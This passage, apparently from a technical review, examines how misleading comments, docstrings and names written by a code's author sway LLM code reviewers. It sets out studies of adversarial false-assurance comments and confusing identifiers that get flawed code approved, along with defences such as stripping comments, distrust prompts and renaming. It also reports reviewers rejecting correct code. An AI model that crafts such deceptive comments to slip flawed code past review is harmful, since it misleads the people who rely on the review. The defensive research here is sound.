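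Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested more adversarial comments on newer models. Thornton wrote 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known security flaw, and prepared versions that differed only in their comments. One version had no comments, and others had accurate, neutral or subtly misleading ones. The main adversarial version combined several false assurances, such as claims of a past security review, a reference to an invented ticket and a claim that an outside system handled the danger. Eight models then listed the vulnerabilities they found.

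| Model (release) | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, adversarial comments | Change in miss rate (points) | Flaws lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 95.0% | 94.0% | +1.0 | 1 / 0 |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 93.0% | 91.9% | +1.1 | 3 / 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0.0 | 4 / 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat (version not given) | 89.0% | 93.0% | −4.0 | 1 / 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro (version not given) | 96.1% | 92.0% | +4.1 | 5 / 2 |
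| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 72.0% | 71.0% | +1.0 | 12 / 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | 70.0% | 72.0% | −2.0 | 10 / 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B (2024) | 53.0% | 58.0% | −5.0 | 12 / 17 |

The last column counts flaws a model found only without the comments and those it found only with them. None of the changes was statistically significant. Thornton also tried more elaborate deceptions on 30 of the programs with the five commercial models, and they worked no better.

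A non-significant result for a single model doesn't rule out a modest effect. Thornton regards a five-point rise in the miss rate as the level that matters in practice. But if a model stopped catching five flaws and caught no new ones, the test would give p = 0.06, above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Each model also saw each version only once, so the results mix random variation between runs with the effect of the comments.

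The pooled results are stronger evidence. Over 473 comparisons, the five commercial models missed 14 flaws they had otherwise caught and caught 13 they had otherwise missed. The change in their average miss rate has a rough 95% range of −2 to +2 points. This range is calculated from the table and treats the comparisons as independent, although the models were given the same programs. Even the top of the range is far below the 12-point rise in false acceptances that praise caused in GPT-4o.

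All 100 programs were faulty, so the study can't show whether the comments changed the false rejection rate (how often a model rejects correct code), and d′ can't be calculated.

### Why the results conflict

Newer models may well have learned to distrust comments, but that can't be the main reason Thornton found no net effect, because three of the models tested came out in 2024 and showed none either. One of them, Llama 3.3 70B, is a close relative of Llama-3.1-70B, whose false acceptance rate on Python rose by 25 points when someone wrote "correct code" above the program.

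High scores may also make an effect harder to see, but they don't explain why the three open models showed none. Without comments, Claude Opus 4.6 missed only 5% of the flaws. That leaves plenty of room to get worse, but moving a reviewer's threshold changes few verdicts when most flaws lie far from it. If praise shifts every reviewer as much as it shifted GPT-4o on wrong Python programs, a reviewer that misses 5% of flaws would miss about 9%. Across the five commercial models, the expected rise is between 3 and 7 points, which is hard to detect in a single model with 100 programs. The three open models missed between 28% and 47% of the flaws without comments, so the same shift should have added 11 or 12 points to their miss rates. Instead, the flaws they newly caught slightly outnumbered those they newly missed.

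The kind of fault may matter more. Thornton's programs were 15 to 60 lines long, and each contained a flaw that conventional scanning tools can detect. A reviewer that recognises a dangerous pattern has evidence against a misleading comment, but a logic error in a contest program offers no such pattern. Shahriar and colleagues found that vulnerabilities that require reasoning about the code's meaning were 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to misleading context as those with a recognisable surface pattern. The same adversarial comment misled several models on only one of Thornton's programs, which had a flaw in a multi-step authorisation process.

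The results for DeepSeek suggest the same thing. Its chat model found slightly more flaws with Thornton's false assurances than without comments, but in Liu and Gao's audits of real C and C++ functions, false assurances lowered its score by 11 points. Those functions were much harder. In a preliminary test, the model judged both the vulnerable and the repaired version correctly in only 10 of 30 pairs. The two studies aren't directly comparable, since Liu and Gao's assurances came from a tool and DeepSeek may have updated the model between them. Difficulty alone also can't explain why false assurances had little effect on Thornton's open models, which missed many flaws.

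The scoring might explain that. Thornton counted a flaw as found if the response contained any keyword listed for that flaw. Suppose a reviewer wrote that a query looked open to injection but that the outside system mentioned in the comment made it safe. The keyword would count as a detection, even though the comment had misled the reviewer. Thornton argues that scoring errors cancel out because the same list applies to both versions of a program. But only the version with comments contains a justification the reviewer could accept, or wording it could repeat.

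Thornton audited 74 responses by hand. Of the 14 on the more elaborate comments, one echoed the comment's words, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate as high as 21%. Another result in the study suggests that plain echoing was rare. Accurate comments that warned of the flaw raised detection by three points at most, whereas they should have pushed it close to 100% if models habitually repeated what they read. This result isn't evidence about reviewers who name the flaw and then excuse it.

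The comments also differed. A false assurance about a particular danger may draw attention to that danger, while "correct code" doesn't mention one. Liu and Gao describe related studies with differing results. In one, blunt reassurance in the text of a pull request could backfire by making the reviewer suspicious. In another, called ALIBI, comments with invented safety claims got vulnerable code past model detectors.

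On this evidence, recognisable flaws and lenient scoring explain the results better than newer models or high scores do. A reviewer probably relies on a comment unless it can detect the fault itself. The median function is a fairly easy case because taking the upper middle value is a familiar mistake. A fault in an unusual business rule would be harder to detect.

### An experiment that could decide

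The easiest step would be to reread Thornton's saved responses and record whether the reviewer treated each flaw as a real problem, instead of whether it used a keyword. If the reviewer often named a flaw but excused it, the null result would be weaker.

A full test needs right and wrong versions of the same programs. Half the faults should be security flaws and half ordinary errors of logic, matched so that reviewers find them equally often when there are no comments. Each program would appear without comments, with a neutral comment, with praise, with a specific false assurance, and with a false statement of the requirement like the one in the median docstring. Reviewers from 2024 and from late 2026 would give an explicit verdict and a list of faults, several times for each version. The competing explanations predict different results:

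| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Newer models resist comments | Comments move the 2024 models on both kinds of fault, and the 2026 models on neither |
| Recognisable flaws protect the reviewer | Comments move verdicts on errors of logic more than on security flaws, in old and new models |
| High scores hide the effect | Comments move verdicts only on faults that reviewers often miss |
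| Keyword scoring hides the effect | Verdicts change while the keyword count stays the same |
| Naming a danger draws attention to it | Praise moves verdicts and specific assurances don't |

The neutral comment is there to separate the effect of what a comment claims from the effect of having a comment at all. It would also be worth testing the same sentence in a docstring and in an ordinary comment. None of the experiments above compares the two, so there is no basis yet for treating either as more persuasive.

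### Results for the newest models

The newest model in any of these tests of comments inside code is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, lists many later releases, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra (September) and Gemini 4 Argon (October). No one seems to have published measurements of how an author's comments affect these three models' verdicts.

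The nearest recent evidence concerns text other than code comments and docstrings. Liu and Gao's October 2026 study found that false assurances from a tool still misled several models. *CRJudgeBench* (September 2026) tested whether models can tell sound review comments from plausible but invalid ones. The best model, GLM-5.3, caught 20.8% of the 130 invalid comments, and the models in general leaned strongly towards trusting what they read. Those comments came from reviewers, not the code's author, but the skill is closely related because in both cases the model has to check a confident statement about code against the code itself.

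## Removing comments and docstrings, or telling the reviewer to distrust them

Before the review starts, an operator can either strip author framing from the reviewer's copy of the submission or leave it in and tell the reviewer to distrust it and judge only the code. Stripping takes more work, but it ensures that the removed text can't influence the verdict.

### How to strip a Python file

Searching for text patterns would damage the code. A rule that deletes everything after a `#` would cut the colour code `"#ff0000"` in half, and a rule that deletes triple-quoted text would remove the database queries that many programs store that way. Python's own parser can tell these cases apart. The procedure has five steps:

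1. Make a copy for the reviewer and leave the original alone, so that tests and scanners still run on what the author submitted.
2. Find the comments with the `tokenize` module and cut each one from its `#` to the end of the line.
3. Find the docstrings with the `ast` module. Replace each one with an empty string (`""`) and leave blank lines where the rest of it stood. The empty string matters because some functions contain nothing but a docstring, and Python rejects an empty function body.
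4. Keep any text that a tool or the program itself reads.
5. Confirm that the code is otherwise unchanged.

Every line break stays where it was, so "line 8" means the same line in the reviewer's findings, a scanner's report and the original file.

Step 4 needs the most judgement:

| Text | What reads it | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| `# type:` comments | Type checkers | The whole directive |
| `# noqa`, `# nosec`, `# pylint: disable` | Linters and security scanners | The directive and its rule codes, without the author's reason |
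| `# pragma: no cover` | Coverage tools | The directive |
| Examples marked `>>>` in a docstring | The doctest module | The examples and their expected results, which need the same checks as any other test |
| A docstring the program uses through `__doc__` | The program, often for its help text | The whole text, labelled as program output |

The case in the last row can affect more than help text. Libraries such as docopt build a program's command-line options from its docstring. Other languages need their own parsers and lists of exceptions. In Go, for example, a comment that starts with `//go:embed` puts the contents of a file into the program.

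For step 5, Python can compare the two syntax trees, the structures it builds from source code before running it. Here `original` and `stripped` hold the text of the two versions:

```python
import ast

CAN_HAVE_DOCSTRING = (ast.Module, ast.ClassDef,
                      ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)

def structure(source):
    tree = ast.parse(source)
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
        if isinstance(node, CAN_HAVE_DOCSTRING):
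            if ast.get_docstring(node) is not None:
                node.body[0].value.value = ""
    return ast.dump(tree)

assert structure(original) == structure(stripped)
assert original.count("\n") == stripped.count("\n")
```

This check ignores comments and treats all docstrings as equal, so it won't detect a lost directive or missing help text. Running the linters, doctests and test suite on both versions and comparing the results can catch those.

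If the reviewer receives a diff instead of whole files, the operator should strip comments and docstrings from the old and new versions before comparing them, because a diff of the original files would include any comments in the changed lines. Stripping also hides any warning that the author deleted from the old code, so the operator should list deleted comments separately.

Before stripping, the median function looks like this:

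```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of values.

    For even lengths, returns the upper middle value, as specified.
    """
    # Verified: handles all edge cases
    checked = sorted(values)
    return checked[len(checked) // 2]
```

The reviewer's copy looks like this:

```python
def median(values):
    ""

    checked = sorted(values)
    return checked[len(checked) // 2]
```

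Stripping the comments and docstrings removes the false "as specified" and the claim of a check that nobody can confirm. It leaves the name `checked`, the two weakened tests, and any log and error messages, since those messages are part of what the program does.

### Does stripping make reviewers miss more?

Thornton advises against stripping comments, arguing that it removes context weaker models depend on. The advice comes from a follow-up to the security study in which adversarial comments had no significant effect on any model. In the follow-up, four of the commercial models reviewed the programs again after a script removed the comments.

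| Model | Flaws found, no comments | Flaws found, adversarial comments | Flaws found after stripping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 89.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The main evidence against stripping comments is that DeepSeek's rate fell from 93.0% to 89.0%. But its rate was also 89.0% on code that never had comments, so stripping only removed the gain the adversarial comments seemed to have produced. That gain came from only six changed results and could easily be chance (p = 0.219). The deleted comments were also false assurances, so the fall is hard to explain as a loss of helpful context. The test also left out the three open models, which were much weaker than DeepSeek.

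The last two columns don't cover the same set of reviews either. The baseline comes from at most 100 programs per model, each judged once, and 100 judgements can't produce a rate of 96.9%. All the published defence rates fit 290 judgements per model, and dividing 4,646 runs among four models and four defences also gives about 290. Most likely, the 290 judgements cover two kinds of comment on all 100 programs and three more kinds on a subset of 30. That subset was easier, with a detection rate without comments of 98.0%, compared with 90.5% on the other 70 programs.

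Thornton's rates for each kind of comment give a fairer baseline. With the comments left in, the same mix of programs would give rates of about 95.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 94.4% for GPT-5.2 and 92.4% for DeepSeek. The estimate excludes Sonar Pro, which has no result for one kind of comment. On this estimate, removing the comments raised Claude's rate by 1.4 points and GPT-5.2's by 1.5, and lowered DeepSeek's by 3.4.

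Even the 3.4 points may be mostly noise. DeepSeek's results on uncommented code predict 91.4% for this mix, but its rate after stripping was 89.0%. Stripped code and uncommented code should be the same text, so comments can't explain the 2.4-point gap. The 290 judgements also cover only 100 different programs once the comments are removed, so a single hard program can count up to five times.

Thornton's data therefore don't show that stripping the comments does harm, and they can't show much benefit because the comments caused little net damage.

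Removing comments has a clearer benefit where they did change verdicts. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, the judges saw programs both with and without the comment "correct code", so deleting it gives back exactly the uncommented version. Stripping would therefore undo the leniency that the praise created, leading to fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. With real review tools, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that redacting the author's accompanying text restored detection in all the cases where that text had affected the verdict.

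### What a reviewer loses with true comments

Stripping removes accurate comments along with false ones. How much that costs seems to depend on the model and the task.

The largest benefits from comments appear in models trained for a single task. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that comments raised a repair model's rate of exact fixes to 91% above its baseline, even without the comments that explain how the code works. Comments generated from the buggy code left performance the same or slightly worse. This matters for review because an author who misunderstands the task also writes comments that match the faulty code.

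*Fine-Tuning Code Language Models to Detect Cross-Language Bugs* (2025) found that comments usually helped specially trained detectors find more bugs, though some detectors also raised more false alarms. GPT-4o-mini, the only general-purpose model in the comparison, did not consistently benefit. One drawback of comments was that they pushed out some of the code, because the specially trained detectors read a fixed length of text.

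Wrong comments seem to harm general-purpose models more than missing ones do. *Inside Out* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which incorrect comments substantially worsened models' understanding of code, while missing or incomplete comments had only minor effects. It also cites a study in which most models answered questions about long code better after the comments were removed. Neither study directly measured approval or rejection, but they suggest that an operator who can't tell true comments from false ones loses less by removing them all than by keeping them.

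Removing comments can also make code look worse to a reviewer that judges general quality. Simões and Venson (2025), in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, asked nine models to score the readability of 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, ten times each, then repeated this with the comments removed. Of the 108 average scores, 38 fell and 9 rose, and most of the others did not change. The number of explanations that mentioned a lack of documentation rose from 17 to 64, out of 1,080. Confusing names had a far larger effect, as 96 of the 108 scores fell when the researchers renamed variables and methods after vegetables and spices.

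These scores measure readability, so they don't show whether a reviewer would reject correct code for lacking comments. The operator can easily reduce that risk by telling the reviewer that a script removed the comments and that their absence is not a fault. If the specification requires documentation, someone can check it separately in the original code.

### Telling the reviewer to distrust comments

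A distrust instruction adds one sentence to the prompt and leaves the comments and docstrings in place. Thornton tested one that told the reviewer to treat all comments and docstrings as untrusted and to analyse only the executable code. With the standard prompt, adversarial comments made the five commercial models miss 14 flaws that they found without comments. There were 4 such misses with the distrust instruction and 10 with a third prompt, which prescribed a method for tracing data through the program.

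If the instruction had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would occur about 3% of the time. The improvement may well be real, but the 3% figure understates the uncertainty because several of the 14 misses were in the same programs. The count also excludes newly found flaws. Under the standard prompt, these almost cancelled out the misses, but Thornton gives no matching count for the distrust instruction, so its net effect on detection is unclear.

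A reviewer told to distrust comments still reads them, and may repeat their content in its own reasoning. *ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found that this instruction gave limited protection against comments tailored to the reviewer, while filtering out unverifiable comments before the review gave the most consistent protection.

Telling the reviewer to distrust comments is therefore a poor substitute for stripping them, but it is worth adding because it can help with text that stripping has to leave in, such as help messages and doctest examples.

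### Scanner findings and warnings about suspicious comments

Thornton's best result came from giving the reviewer the findings of a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known faults without running it. The prompt might include a warning of a possible SQL injection on line 15, with an instruction to verify it. Detection averaged 96.9% across the four models, with little difference between them.

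This test was unusually favourable to the method. Static analysers can detect the flaw in all of these programs, so the extra text pointed the reviewer to the answer. Under Thornton's keyword scoring, a reviewer that repeated the scanner's finding to dismiss it could still score a success. The gains also look smaller against the fairer baseline, at 1.7 points for Claude, 2.8 for GPT-5.2 and 4.2 for DeepSeek. Thornton's chart shows a gain of 7.6 points for DeepSeek because it measures from the model's rate on uncommented code.

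Scanner findings are still worth including in a security review because the author's comments can't influence them. However, scanners catch few ordinary logic errors. The median function, for example, is a valid program that returns the wrong number, so a security scanner has nothing to flag.

Thornton also used about 30 text patterns to detect suspicious comments, and added a warning to the prompt when one matched. These warnings recovered none of the 57 misses that Thornton used to compare the defences, whereas stripping comments recovered 17 and scanner findings recovered 27. According to Thornton, the warnings didn't help because the comments had not caused those misses.

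The recovery figures are hard to interpret, however. The baseline rates for the four models imply fewer than 30 misses, not 57. Detection with warnings also averaged 95.1%, above the published baseline of 92.5%. On the same reviews, detection could not have risen if the warnings recovered no misses. The difference in samples probably explains much of these discrepancies.

Patterns have a more basic weakness in a review like that of the median function. They could easily catch "Verified: handles all edge cases", but "as specified" is an ordinary phrase that also appears in honest docstrings. A rule that flagged it would raise so many warnings that the reviewer would learn little from each one.

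### Asking for test cases first

Giving the reviewer something else to reason from can also reduce the influence of comments. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, the researchers asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to devise test cases for each Python program and judge the code by them. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Praise raised the false acceptance rate by 11.7 percentage points under the standard prompt and by 6.7 under the new one. False descriptions of the task lowered the approval rate for correct programs by 10.8 and 3.3 points respectively.

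The new prompt also made the judge worse on programs without comments. It approved 63.8% of the correct programs, down from 79.7%, and rejected 69.7% of the incorrect ones, up from 63.5%. Average accuracy fell from 71.6% to 66.75%. Part of the change comes from a stricter threshold for approval, but sensitivity (d′) also fell, from 1.18 to 0.87.

The same results allow a direct comparison with stripping. This table shows what happens to programs that arrive with the comment "correct code":

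| Treatment | Right programs rejected | Wrong programs approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt, comment left in | 11.9% | 48.2% |
| Test cases first, comment left in | 28.1% | 37.0% |
| Standard prompt, comment stripped | 20.3% | 36.5% |

Removing comments and docstrings reduces false acceptances about as much as the test-case prompt does, with fewer false rejections. The result comes from a single older model, and the experiment changed only its prompt. Writing tests should help a reviewer much more if it can run them, because it then gets the code's output instead of having to predict it.

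### The cost of a more suspicious reviewer

None of Thornton's programs was correct, so the study can't show how often a distrust instruction makes a reviewer reject sound code. The closest evidence comes from Jin and Chen, who gave five models the same correct and faulty programs with three prompts. One asked for a yes or no, another also for an explanation, and the fullest for an explanation and a fix. These are the results on HumanEval, a collection of short Python tasks, with the false rejection rate first and the false acceptance rate second:

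| Model | Yes or no | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0.0% | 73.2% / 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

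Compared with the yes-or-no prompt, the fullest prompt made all five models reject more correct programs and approve fewer faulty ones. The change ranged from about 9 points for Gemini to 47 for GPT-4o. Asking only for an explanation had mixed effects. Mistral Small rejected slightly fewer correct programs but approved twice as many faulty ones.

These prompts don't mention comments, so they can't show what an instruction to distrust them would do. They do show that wording meant to make a review more careful can make it more hostile instead. An instruction to distrust the author may well do the same, but nobody seems to have measured how it affects reviews of correct code.

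Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the reasons that models gave for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48.2% were claims of a logic error, often without an input that would show it. Another 13.2% were claims of a mistake at a boundary, such as the first or last item in a list, and 11.7% were misreadings of the requirement. A reviewer should therefore have to support each rejection with the clause that the code violates, an input, the required result and the code's actual result, rather than a vague objection such as "may fail on unusual input". For the median function, the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` with 2.5 required and 3 returned meets that standard.

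Jin and Chen also tested an automatic check on rejections. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, their system ran both versions on the collection's own tests and on extra tests GPT-4o generated from the requirement. If the original passed and the fix either behaved identically or broke something, the system changed the verdict to approval. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate under the fullest prompt from 54.8% to 16.3%. The false acceptance rate rose slightly for most models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

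Suppose a reviewer rejects the correct median function because it doesn't handle text, and proposes a version that does. The two versions behave identically on lists of numbers, so the check would overturn the rejection. But the check depends on trustworthy tests, and the correct function would fail the test the author edited. The tests therefore have to come from the specification, and a real project may have far fewer such tests than a benchmark.

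### What to strip, what to keep and where facts should go

The evidence favours stripping as the default, with a short neutral note to the reviewer instead of a strong warning about the author. In practice:

- Strip praise, restated requirements, descriptions of behaviour and remarks about the history of the work. The reviewer can get the requirements from the specification and the behaviour by running the code.
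- Keep directives, doctest examples and help text, but cut any reasons or assurances that the author attached to them.
- Keep admissions that something is unfinished, as leads for the reviewer.
- Keep comments that were in the last approved version and that the author did not write or edit. If the new code contradicts one of them, the reviewer should know.
- Take out needed facts, but don't throw them away. Send them to the owner of the specification.

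The last item needs a person or agent who did not write the code and has not read the author's conversation. This checker looks for evidence of the fact outside the submission, such as the vendor's documentation, a hardware data sheet or a trial call to the real service. If the fact holds, the specification's owner adds it to the specification in new words, with its source. If nobody can confirm it, it goes to the owner as an open question and stays out of the reviewer's copy. This lets the author propose a fact without deciding whether it counts, and the reviewer still has only one standard to apply.

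Suppose the owner checks the billing system's documentation and confirms what the imagined comment claims, that billing accepts only values that occur in the list. The clause about the mean then has to change, but either the lower or the upper middle value could replace the mean, since both occur in the list. The author's code happens to return the upper one. The owner has to choose between them based on what billing needs before the reviewer sees the code again. Whatever the owner decides, the function still raises the wrong error for an empty list.

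## Replacing names that make claims

An operator can delete a misleading comment but has to replace a misleading name, because a program can't run without names. Names also mix information with opinion. In the median function, a reader can learn from the name `checked` that the list comes from an earlier step, but that step wasn't a check.

Replacing every name with a placeholder such as `var1` would be the simplest policy, but it would remove information the reviewer uses along with the false claims. The placeholders also affect the reviewer.

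### What models lose without names

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, distinguish two channels in code, the structure that determines what a program does and the names that convey what it is for. They had four models summarise Python classes before and after renaming, and GPT-4o scored the summaries out of 100. The average score for GPT-4o's own summaries of whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3's fell least, from 87.7 to 76.7. GPT-4o recognised one class as a Minesweeper game from the original names, but without them it only described updates to a grid line by line. Summaries of contest solutions changed much less, probably because the names in those programs convey little to begin with (their median length is about two characters, against eight in the classes).

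A reviewer with a specification already knows what the code is for, so this loss may matter less in review. But after renaming, the same four models also did worse at predicting a program's output, which is closer to the reviewer's work and in principle doesn't depend on names. The table gives their average accuracy, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Names | Classes | Contest solutions |
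|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings that look alike | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Terms from an unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Names that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Part of this loss apparently comes from GPT-4o recalling fewer answers from its training data without the familiar names. When the researchers changed the inputs to the contest solutions, it still gave the answer to the old input 13 times with the original names, but only 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. A reviewer of newly written code has no such answers to recall, so the table probably overstates how much renaming would hurt review. Recall can also cause errors. A reviewer that sees the name `median` may rely on the definition of a median and answer 2.5 for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` when the submitted code returns 3.

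Newer models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when names are replaced. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in short Python programs with common but irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy at predicting outputs fell by less than one point and GPT-5 Nano's by about three, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%. Names can't explain most of that fall, because GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to 79.6% when only the inputs changed. More likely, GPT-5.2 was familiar with the original test questions.

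The grading method can also make renaming look more harmful to performance than it is. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had models write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave. Renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 28.3% to 18.2%, mostly because the grader required names that the task hadn't mentioned. When the researchers graded by behaviour instead, the drop was 3.1 points and could have been due to chance.

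### Missing names and misleading names

The Face/Off study by Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) separates the effect of missing names, which leave the reviewer with less information, from that of misleading names, which point to a wrong answer. The researchers gave each program four sets of names without changing its behaviour: the originals, similar words, anonymous placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and confusing names from an unrelated program. Four large instruction-following models, none newer than 2024, matched code to descriptions, summarised code and completed unfinished functions. Smaller models trained for code also wrote summaries or searched for code that matched a query.

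The matching task most resembles review, because the model had to say whether a description fitted the code. The table shows how often each model accepted a description that did fit.

| Model | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9% | 83.7% | 75.1% | 59.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 81.0% | 73.2% | 70.7% | 47.4% |
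| GPT-4o-mini | 76.5% | 69.3% | 59.5% | 39.2% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 42.9% for GPT-3.5-turbo with anonymous names.) The models rejected almost every description that didn't fit when the code used any of the first three sets of names, but Llama 3 accepted 18% of them when the names were confusing.

Confusing names also lowered scores the most in the other tasks. In search, CodeBERT, one of the smaller models, scored 93.1 out of 100 with the original names, 72.8 with anonymous names and 37.1 with confusing ones. Code completion was the only task where anonymous names sometimes didn't lower the score. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.2% of the problems with the original names, 89.4% with anonymous names and 57.5% with confusing ones.

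Shen and colleagues then had the models choose between the correct description of a program and the description of the program that had supplied the confusing names. With either original or anonymous names, every model except GPT-3.5-turbo chose correctly at least 98.6% of the time. With confusing names, those models chose correctly 73% to 79% of the time, and GPT-3.5-turbo, at 52%, was close to guessing. This suggests that anonymous names mostly made the models reluctant to say yes, since they could still tell the two descriptions apart. Confusing names led them to choose the wrong description more often.

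In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo was given an unfinished function meant to compute the mean absolute deviation of a list. The model completed it correctly with the original names and with anonymous ones. When the function was called `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counted even and odd numbers, although the line above had computed an average.

The researchers showed the models examples with altered names, or told them that names might have changed and that they should anonymise the code before answering. Some scores improved, but a gap remained for every model. Training on anonymised code made the smaller models better at handling confusing names but worse at handling the original ones. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) reports similar evidence from a small case study of a newer model. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in readable code but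 kept them in deliberately scrambled code, even when told to verify each one. Telling a model to ignore names is therefore a weak substitute for replacing them.

Names mattered much less when the surrounding code made the answer plain. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked three models for the type of a variable in 317 cases where nearby lines made the type clear. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In the median function, `checked = sorted(values)` is directly above the line that uses the result, so a reviewer can easily see that nothing gets checked. The same name would be more likely to mislead if the assignment were 200 lines away.

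The evidence on output prediction is mixed. In *When Names Disappear*, misleading names did no more harm than look-alike strings, and on contest solutions they did less harm than placeholders. But *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) found the opposite with small open models. The best model scored 63.8% with the original names, 64.2% with uninformative ones and 51.8% with misleading ones, and the second-best showed the same pattern. Since misleading names also did the most harm in the matching task, it makes sense to replace those first and leave most other names alone.

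### Random names and lenient reviewers

None of these experiments asked a model to approve or reject code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* did, using the same judges and contest programs as in its tests of comments. The researchers replaced every variable and parameter name with 24 random letters. These are the results for Python, with the original names first and the random ones second:

| Judge | Right programs approved | Wrong programs approved |
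|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 87.3% | 36.9% → 44.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% → 43.0% | 7.3% → 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 73.0% | 19.3% → 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 84.3% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 49.0% → 50.0% | 16.5% → 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0% → 19.0% | 5.3% → 7.2% |

All six judges became more lenient with both kinds of program. Across all five programming languages, 80% of the shifts were toward leniency, and the average size of a shift was 4.3 points. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the Python figures, fell by less than 0.2 for five of the six judges, which could be chance.

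The length of the names mattered too. With random single-character names, Gemini 2.0 Flash was stricter than with the original names. With random names of two or more characters it was more lenient, and increasingly so up to the longest tested, 48 characters. Random names still raised Gemini's false acceptance rate by 7.4 points when the prompt asked it to work from test cases, compared with 11.7 points under the standard prompt.

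The researchers suggest that judges take long names as a sign of sophistication. Or long random strings may make the code harder to follow, so that the judge misses faults. One of the paper's examples fits the second explanation. A program that calculates how many power strips someone needs prints 0 when the answer is 1. The judge spotted this error when the code had its original names, but with random names it described the same line and called the output correct.

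Anonymised names therefore affect a reviewer's verdicts too. Placeholders made the models in the Face/Off study accept fewer descriptions that fitted, while random strings made these judges approve more code. An operator who anonymises everything will probably change the reviewer's error rates, but can't be sure in which direction. Comparing verdicts on original and anonymised code also doesn't isolate the influence of the author's opinion, because the difference includes the effect of the new names.

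### A renaming procedure

The procedure below changes as few names as possible. It works on the reviewer's copy, after the operator has stripped the comments and docstrings.

1. **Mark the names that must stay.** These include everything in the specification, everything that other code calls or imports, and every name that comes from a library. In Python, parameter names also belong to the public interface, because a caller can write `median(values=[1, 2, 3])`. Names that the program looks up as text, for example with `getattr`, must stay as well.
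2. **List the remaining names that assert a property.** Typical examples are `checked`, `safe`, `validated`, `sanitised` and `is_correct`. Private helper functions deserve the most attention, because in the Face/Off study changing a function's name affected summaries more than changing a parameter or a variable.
3. **Compare each name with the code that produces the value.** If `validated` holds the result of a function that really does validate its input, the name can stay. If not, or if it is hard to tell, replace it.
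4. **Choose a plain descriptive name.** Take it from the specification if there is a suitable term, and otherwise from the operation that produces the value.
5. **Change the name everywhere it refers to the same thing.** An editor's rename command is safer than search and replace, which may also change text inside strings or an unrelated variable with the same name. Keep a list of old and new names so that the reviewer's findings can be matched to the original code.
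6. **Confirm that the behaviour is unchanged.** Compare the syntax trees, then run the tests on both versions.

Leaving library names unchanged in step 1 also preserves information. When Shen and colleagues hid external names behind new local ones, matching accuracy was another two to four points lower than in a control that added similar but useless code.

The third step needs a person or a model that did not write the code. *Deep Learning-Based Identification of Inconsistent Method Names* (2025) tested five automated tools for finding method names that don't fit the code and reports that they often fail. A search for words such as "safe" can produce the list, but someone still has to judge each entry.

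The preference for descriptive names in step 4 is based on evidence that models use names to understand code, not on a direct test with reviewers. In the TLA+ experiment by Bisharat and colleagues, scores on tasks with meaningful new names and tasks with random ones differed by at most five points, which is some evidence that the choice matters little. But those models were writing specifications rather than judging code. Descriptive names also make the reviewer's findings easier for people to read.

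For the median function, only `checked` needs to change. The name `sorted_values` says what the line does and nothing more:

```python
    sorted_values = sorted(values)
    return sorted_values[len(sorted_values) // 2]
```

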